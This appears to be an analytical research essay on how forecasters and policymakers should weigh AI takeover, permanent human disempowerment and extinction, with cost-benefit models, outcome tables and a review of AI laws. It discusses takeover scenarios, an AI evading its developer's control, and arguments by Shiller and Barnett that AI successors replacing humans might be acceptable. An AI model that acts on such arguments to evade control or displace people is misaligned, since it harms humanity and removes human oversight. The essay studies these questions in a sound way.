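The classes also measure lost potential, not how people feel, although suffering is the most obvious reason survival could be worse than extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. With those weights, a future would be worse than nothing if it contained more than a tenth to a quarter as much suffering as happiness. In defining a bang, Bostrom assumes that being alive is not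 worse than not existing. If that were false, he wrote, a collective decision to stop having children should not count as an existential disaster.

People disagree most about futures in which humans live comfortably without control. Bostrom counts a harm that leaves people alive as terminal if it radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to, as a life sentence in prison does. By that test, someone who wants to raise a family and play music might lose very little under AI rule, but someone who wants to help govern a country would lose the life they aspire to. Ord calls a future a "desired dystopia" if people want it even though it permanently rules out something much better. For example, humanity might choose to live well on Earth forever and never do anything more.

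People's contentment might not even be good evidence that they had chosen such a future. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced technology could design later generations to approve of them, and would then not need surveillance. Those generations would rate their own lives highly, so the Forecasting Research Institute's question about such ratings would not reveal that their approval had been designed.

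### Keeping control and still falling short

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill splits the value of the future into two factors:

Value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. That would normally include a future in which people live comfortably but have no power.

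He illustrates the formula with an 80% chance of surviving and a future that is 10% as good as it could be, figures close to his own views. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk of extinction and disempowerment.

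The result depends on how much better the best futures are than very good ones. MacAskill thinks that even a utopia by ordinary standards, with today's worst problems solved and plenty for everyone, might achieve only a small part of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a utopia is 90% as good as possible, and that people will reach it if they survive, gets the opposite answer, because making survival certain would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%.

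Human control is therefore not enough for a good future on MacAskill's view, so it is less obvious how much is lost when AI takes control. If humans would achieve only a tenth of what was possible, an AI civilization would not have to be very good to match them. MacAskill suspects that most readers will consider the AI civilization worse. But he sees no strong reason why people could judge that but not whether the long-term future would be better with the United States or China in charge.

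### Extinction with worthy successors

Greaves and Ord both allow that extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors replace humanity. Some writers have suggested creating such successors on purpose. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea to two AI researchers, Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994, and discusses a 2024 version by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who propose artificial successors as a kind of insurance against the tragedy of human extinction. One worry is that the proposal accepts extinction too readily, when people should concentrate on avoiding it.

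The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that humanity should engineer its own extinction once these conditions hold:

- The successors can have minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
- Their lives would be significantly better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
- The change would cost existing people comparatively little.
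- Nobody would force it on people. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

Shiller starts from the widely held belief that it is wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who will be born. He finds it hard to accept this while denying that we should make a small sacrifice to greatly benefit future generations. If artificial beings could live without aging, cruelty or irrational desires, we might benefit future generations most by letting such beings take our place. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

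An AI takeover that killed everyone would violate the last two conditions, and nobody would have made sure the first two were met. Shiller's argument therefore does not support letting one happen.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that, on a total utilitarian view, it is unclear whether a future run by AI systems that don't share human preferences would be worse than one run by AI systems that do. The comparison depends on whether the systems are conscious, or at least have preferences that count morally. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably not rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, and most theories explain it by types of information processing that AI could share. He also argues that AI systems trained on human writing would pick up human ideas about what is valuable, and that most humans are not utilitarians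 and might not use their power to create as many happy lives as possible.

Christiano rejects the idea that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they choose to do. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says comparing AI to corporations is as accurate as comparing it to children, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximize something like profit. He thinks that whether an AI has good goals matters more for the long-term future than whether it can suffer or enjoy life, so a conscious PepsiCo would meet Barnett's condition but not Christiano's.

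One reader commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that most value will come from beings who deliberately try to create it. If AI systems had a slightly different idea of a good experience, the same computing power might easily produce a hundredth of the value by human standards. Another reader imagined a million possible sets of values, all built from human moral concepts, with humans and AI each holding a random selection. If each holds 1,000, a person's own values are certain to be among the human ones but have only a 0.1% chance of being among the AI's. This model shows that AI could share human concepts without sharing human goals, but it probably exaggerates the difference, because AI trained on human writing would be more likely to pick up common human values than rare ones.

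The most convincing reason for caution is that extinction cannot be reversed if it turns out to have been a mistake, while people who keep control can still create successors later, after they have learned whether AI is conscious and what it wants.

Some people would reject replacement no matter how happy the successors were. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick argues, then gaining something better does not make up for losing it. Barnett describes a similar view, which he calls species preservationism, but finds it uncompelling. A 2026 newsletter from Forethought outlines a compromise in which current human values govern the nearby region of space, while AI systems use distant regions to create as much value as possible. Humans would hand over most of the universe, but they would survive and still govern themselves nearby.

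### Four outcomes

The table ranks four outcomes from best (1) to worst (4) on three moral views. The person-affecting view here counts only people alive today, and the self-government view gives priority to humans deciding their own future. The rankings assume that AI treats any survivors well, that an AI-run future is worth 5% of a human-run one, and that AI continues its own civilization if all humans die.

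| Outcome | Person-affecting view | Total view | Self-government view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dead, control kept | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% dead, control kept | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody dead, control lost | 1 | 3 | 3 (tied) |
| Everyone dead | 4 | 4 | 3 (tied) |

On a person-affecting view, outcomes with fewer deaths rank higher, as long as life under AI is good. If AI tortured people, survival without control could rank last, below extinction.

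On the strictest self-government view, survival without control and extinction are equally bad because humans govern themselves in neither. A milder version would prefer survival because the survivors' lives still matter. Someone who considers permanent servitude worse than death would prefer extinction. Supporters of the self-government view must also decide whether a voluntary handover counts as a loss, since freely choosing to give up power is an act of self-government.

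The total ranking depends on how good the AI civilization is. Suppose again that 8 billion people are alive and 800 billion more will live if civilization continues, and that the chance of recovery is 99% after a 10% loss and 90% after a 90% loss. These are the expected losses, in billions of lives:

| Outcome | AI-run future worth 5% | Worth 50% | Worth 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dead, control kept | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
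| 90% dead, control kept | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Nobody dead, control lost | 760 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone dead, AI continues | 768 | 408 | 48 |

In the first column, killing everyone makes a takeover only 1% worse. In the last column, even extinction is less bad than a disaster that kills 90% of people but leaves humans in control, because the successors are nearly as good as humans and the disaster carries a 10% risk that civilization never recovers.

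Extinction could also happen without AI successors, for example if people used AI to make a pathogen. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization on Earth. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are treated as 50%, there is a 75% chance that someone would replace humanity. If these replacements were as good as humans, the expected loss from extinction would be 8 billion present lives and a quarter of the 800 billion future ones, or 208 billion. A bloodless takeover would then be worse than extinction unless the AI-run future was worth at least 74% of a human-run one. If nobody ever replaced humanity, extinction would lose 808 billion lives and the takeover would be less bad in every column. The chances of replacement are guesses, so we can't say firmly, on the total view,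 whether survival without control is better than extinction.

If the AI-run future is worth 5% of a human-run one, supporters of both the total view and the self-government view must prefer the deaths of more than 7 billion people to a takeover that physically harms nobody, a conclusion many people will find hard to accept. On the total view, this remains true until the AI-run future is worth about 89% of a human-run one.

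### Which question should a survey ask?

People who hold a person-affecting view need an estimate of the death toll, such as the share of humanity that AI will kill by 2100. A separate estimate of extinction risk adds little for them, because on their view killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 90% of people. They also need to know how survivors would live, since the death toll wouldn't reflect mass suffering.

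Supporters of the self-government view need a question about permanent loss of control. It should distinguish a seizure of power from a voluntary handover, so that people who disagree about handovers can use the same results.

People who hold the total view need a question about control too, plus an extinction question that specifies whether AI continues a civilization afterwards. For those who value humanity for its own sake, the extinction question is essential and should count only humans.

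AI Impacts' combined question about extinction or disempowerment therefore suits readers who think the two outcomes are about equally bad, as in the first column of the table. It is less useful to readers who care mainly about deaths, because it combines extinction with an outcome that might kill nobody.

Researchers should keep moral value out of the definition of extinction. One proposed definition would count a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, but a world run by an AI without consciousness as extinction. A reader objected that forecasters who disagreed about what is valuable would then disagree about whether extinction had happened. It is clearer to ask whether any humans are alive and whether AI runs a civilization, and to ask separately how valuable that civilization is.

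Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI permanently takes control, and expects a quarter of such takeovers to kill everyone and takeovers to kill half of humanity on average. The chance of extinction from a takeover is then 5%, and the expected death toll is 10% of humanity, or about 830 million people. Researchers who asked this person only about extinction would learn the 5%, but not the chance of a takeover or the expected death toll.

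## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on extinction?

Governments usually decide how much to spend on preventing deaths by using cost-benefit analysis, which gives extinction no special status. Analysts estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, multiply that number by a dollar value per life, and compare the result with the measure's cost. If AI safety measures pass this test by preventing smaller disasters, the case for them does not depend on the risk of extinction.

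The dollar value is the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how people treat small risks, for example, how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

### An example for the United States

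Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI kills 10% of the 340 million people in the United States. This probability is close to the 2.13% that the XPT superforecasters gave for a global AI catastrophe by 2100.

Expected deaths = 0.02 × 0.10 × 340 million = 680,000

A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, prevents 68,000 expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the policy is worth $966 billion, or about $2,840 per American.

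The official figure suits this example because the policy lowers each person's risk of death by only 2 in 10,000, and studies of what people will pay for a lower risk of death often use a change of about 1 in 10,000. The figure works less well for large risks, since it would put the deaths of 34 million people at $483 trillion, which is about 17 times the country's annual GDP and more than anyone could pay.

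Agencies also discount future benefits, so a life saved decades from now counts for less. The White House budget office adopted new guidance on this in 2023 but went back to the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7% a year. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7%.

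The table shows what the $966 billion is worth today if the policy prevents deaths later. The last column assumes that the policy costs $50 billion now and either cuts the risk by a tenth or does nothing.

| Time until the deaths | Discount rate | Value today | Chance of success that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $966 billion | 5% |
| 10 years | 3% | $718 billion | 7% |
| 10 years | 7% | $491 billion | 10% |
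| 25 years | 3% | $461 billion | 11% |
| 25 years | 7% | $178 billion | 28% |
| 50 years | 3% | $220 billion | 23% |
| 50 years | 7% | $33 billion | Not even 100% |

The policy is easy to justify if the danger is ten years away, but impossible to justify at a 7% discount rate if it is 50 years away. The table somewhat overstates the chance of success needed for later dates, because the Department of Transportation raises its figure as incomes grow. But it ignores the possibility that a policy backfires, for example by driving AI development to less careful companies. If a policy had a 10% chance of raising the risk by a tenth, its chance of success would have to be 10 percentage points higher than the table shows.

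### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and reason as follows:

1. Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade.
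2. The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers that decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
3. Each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, and with ten years of discounting at 7%, those lives are worth $646 billion.

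The package passes the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious assumptions. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Using today's $14.2 million in the cautious version doubles the $646 billion to about $1.3 trillion.

The weakest step is the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds like ours and finding it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

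Another problem is that Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% for AI as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths. Ord's figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could leave billions of people alive under permanent AI rule. If AI is excluded from the estimate, the risk is about 8% a century, and the package would have to remove 12% of it instead of 5%.

That would not undermine the case for the whole package, because most of the money is for pandemics. The measures they list cost about $320 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They also argue that preventing disasters like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, would be enough to justify the cost of the pandemic measures. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so the case for its share of the package still depends on forecasts.

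The case for reducing AI risk does not depend on a high estimate of that risk. At $14.2 million per life and without discounting, spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing a tenth of all Americans by 1 in 48,000. Someone who puts that chance at 2% need only believe that the spending removes about a thousandth of the risk.

### Jones's estimates

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from this comparison. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. His rule for how much to spend is:

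s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured as a multiple of what that person consumes in a year. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right side is 1.8%, so the best level of spending is a little under 1.8% of GDP.

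The full model usually recommends much more:

| Assumptions | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk in ten years, half of it removable, and one year's GDP would remove half of that | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Baseline, plus as many future people as are alive today | 29.5% |

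Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions and no weight on future people. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

Jones writes about extinction, but only the last row of the table gives weight to people not yet born. The other rows describe a person who cares about their own survival, and that person faces the same risk from a 1% chance that everyone dies as from a 10% chance that a tenth of people die. The argument therefore works equally well for smaller catastrophes.

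The case for reducing AI risk depends heavily on whose forecasts are right. If catastrophes with survivors kill a tenth of people, the XPT superforecasters' medians for 2050 imply that each person's risk of dying is about 0.1%. At that level, the optimal spending in Jones's baseline is zero. The AI experts' figures imply a risk of about 1.5%, which justifies very large spending.

But the recommendation of zero is hard to believe, because the model doesn't include any cheap early measures. In the baseline, spending 1% of a year's GDP, or about $290 billion, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If the first few billion dollars of research and testing achieve more than that, some spending is worthwhile even on the superforecasters' figures.

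### How many of the expected deaths come from extinction?

Extinction matters even to someone who counts only people alive today, because it would kill ten times as many of them as a catastrophe that kills 10%. The table gives estimates of extinction's share of all expected deaths from AI catastrophes, based on the XPT medians. These estimates are rough because they involve subtracting one median from another.

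| Group and deadline | If other catastrophes kill 10% | If other catastrophes kill 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 30% | 13% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 68% | 42% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 74% | 48% |
| AI experts, 2100 | 77% | 53% |

In the US example, if the 2% includes a 0.38% chance of extinction, expected deaths rise from 680,000 to about 1.8 million, and the value of the policy rises in proportion. An analyst who leaves extinction out underestimates the benefits by almost two-thirds. The omission matters for expensive or doubtful policies, but not for a cheap policy that passes the test without counting extinction.

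### Future generations and a long halt

Extinction matters far more if future people count. Suppose again that 800 billion people will live if civilization continues. Cutting a 0.38% risk of extinction by a tenth would then save, in expectation, about 3 million present lives and 300 million future ones.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify policies that voters would not accept. A government that acted on it would pay researchers high salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund such projects. Shulman and Thornley therefore want advocates to ask only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect these measures to achieve most of the possible reduction in existential risk, because the best measures pass the test and further ones would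 partly reduce the same risks. In their example, either safer research or an early-warning system alone would cut a 1% risk to 0.5%, but adding the second to the first would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

Critics of the chapter reply that many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice. One reason it could be especially bad is the loss of what earlier generations built and handed down. The reply is convincing, because the extreme policies follow only if future people outweigh everything else. When Jones gives weight to a future population the size of today's, his recommended spending roughly doubles but does not use up the whole budget.

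A long halt to AI development is harder to justify than research or testing, because people would lose AI's benefits. Jones found in earlier work that people who care only about themselves should accept fairly large risks from AI if it also makes them live longer. In an invented example, AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, and a ten-year halt would delay this but remove all risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The halt costs 60 million lives. These are the lives it saves in expectation, if catastrophes with survivors kill a tenth of people:

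| Forecasts | Present lives saved | Future lives saved | Is the halt worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 46 million | 3 billion | Only if future lives count |
| XPT AI experts | 324 million | 24 billion | Yes, either way |

The case for reducing AI risk therefore depends on extinction for people with low estimates of the risk, but not for those with high ones. However, no real halt would remove all the risk, and a halt that removed only a tenth of it would fail the test on both groups' figures unless future lives were counted.

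### Dividing money between hazards

Superforecasters in the XPT thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. Either hazard could rank first by expected deaths, depending on how many people die in catastrophes that leave survivors. AI causes slightly more expected deaths if those catastrophes kill 10% of people, but nuclear weapons cause more if the share is 30%.

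The XPT's organizers asked participants to divide resources between hazards in three ways, once at the start and once after the tournament:

- an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk
- the time of 100 new researchers
- $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk, in a world where nobody else was spending anything on it

Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in every case but one. When the superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

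Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded compared with other hazards, which would explain why they put it first when dividing an extra $10,000 but not when dividing $50 billion from scratch. The wording could also explain the difference, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, and superforecasters' forecasts rank the hazards differently for the two. But neither explanation is complete, because superforecasters initially put AI first on the $50 billion question.

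The results show that people can prioritize AI for new funding while putting its extinction risk below 1%. Existing spending matters as much as the size of the risk, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on preventing AI catastrophes, compared with about $3 billion for US biosecurity in 2019.

Ryan Greenblatt says in his notes for Redwood Research that people should probably act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether they put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 10% or 90%. Humans would lose control in each case, and the long-term future would probably be much worse.

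He is right for people who care mainly about the long-term future or about human self-government, because for them a takeover is a disaster even if nobody dies. The claim is weaker for those who care only about people alive today. For them, a takeover that kills 90% of people is 3.6 times as bad as one that kills 25%, which could easily change whether they rank AI above or below pandemics. They might still choose the same AI policies, since preventing a takeover prevents the deaths that would follow.

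### Prevention or recovery

The distinction between extinction and catastrophe matters most for measures that take effect after a disaster has started. Hospitals, emergency food and spare power equipment could save hundreds of millions of people in a catastrophe, and would be valuable even if humanity were certain to survive. Refuges, shelters where a small group could outlast a disaster and rebuild, would save very few of the people alive today but could prevent extinction.

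Most refuges would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Some refuges would pass the ordinary test, since an island that can seal its borders in a pandemic also protects everyone who already lives there.

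Refuges protect better against pandemics and nuclear war than against hostile AI, which could look for the survivors or keep them from rebuilding. Someone who worries mainly about extinction from AI should spend more on prevention, while someone who worries about the death of 10% of humanity should also pay for resilience, particularly against attacks on power, food and hospitals.

### Where the law draws the line

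California and New York regulate AI disasters that are millions of times smaller than a 10% loss of humanity. The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

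- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's law originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers have since replaced that text, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition as California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's threshold also fell. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

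Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The act requires federal assessments of global catastrophic risks but sets no rules for AI companies. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm human civilization on a global scale, with no minimum death toll. It defines existential risk separately, as the potential for human extinction.

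| Text | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
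| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Significant harm to civilization | No figure |
| 2023 statement on AI risk | Extinction | None |

In May 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The XPT superforecasters estimated that pandemics and nuclear war are very unlikely to cause extinction, so the statement compares AI with dangers that governments already take seriously for other reasons.

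Unlike a statement, which can name the outcome its signatories fear most, a law has to define an outcome that companies can assess and courts can judge. The state definition's thresholds for deaths and damage are also roughly consistent with the official value of a statistical life, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million.

Extinction would easily meet the state thresholds, but neither law sets stricter duties for a model that might kill everyone than for one that might kill 60 people. Both laws let companies set several tiers of thresholds in their own safety frameworks. New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, regardless of the size of the danger. The single-incident requirement also excludes a gradual takeover in which AI systems legally buy up most of the world's resources. A sudden takeover without deaths would probably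 count, because AI would evade control and people would lose more than $1 billion in property.

### Does talk of extinction help or distract?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

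This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because lawmakers have limited time and may have to choose between bills even if voters care about both problems. A few headlines may also affect people differently than years of news coverage.

It is less clear whether talk of extinction increases support for regulation. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience, but that doesn't show that it increased support. Most Americans may also consider the probability of extinction too low to make it the top priority, since their median threshold for doing so was 30% in the study by Coleman and colleagues. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is well short of that, although a cost-benefit analysis can justify spending billions of dollars on a risk far below 30%.

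Shulman and Thornley therefore recommend cost-benefit arguments in politics. One critic answered that these arguments persuade civil servants who have to apply cost-benefit tests, but bore or even repel voters and politicians. Both views could be right, but about different audiences. In the findings that introduce SB 53, California's lawmakers named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and did not need to mention extinction.
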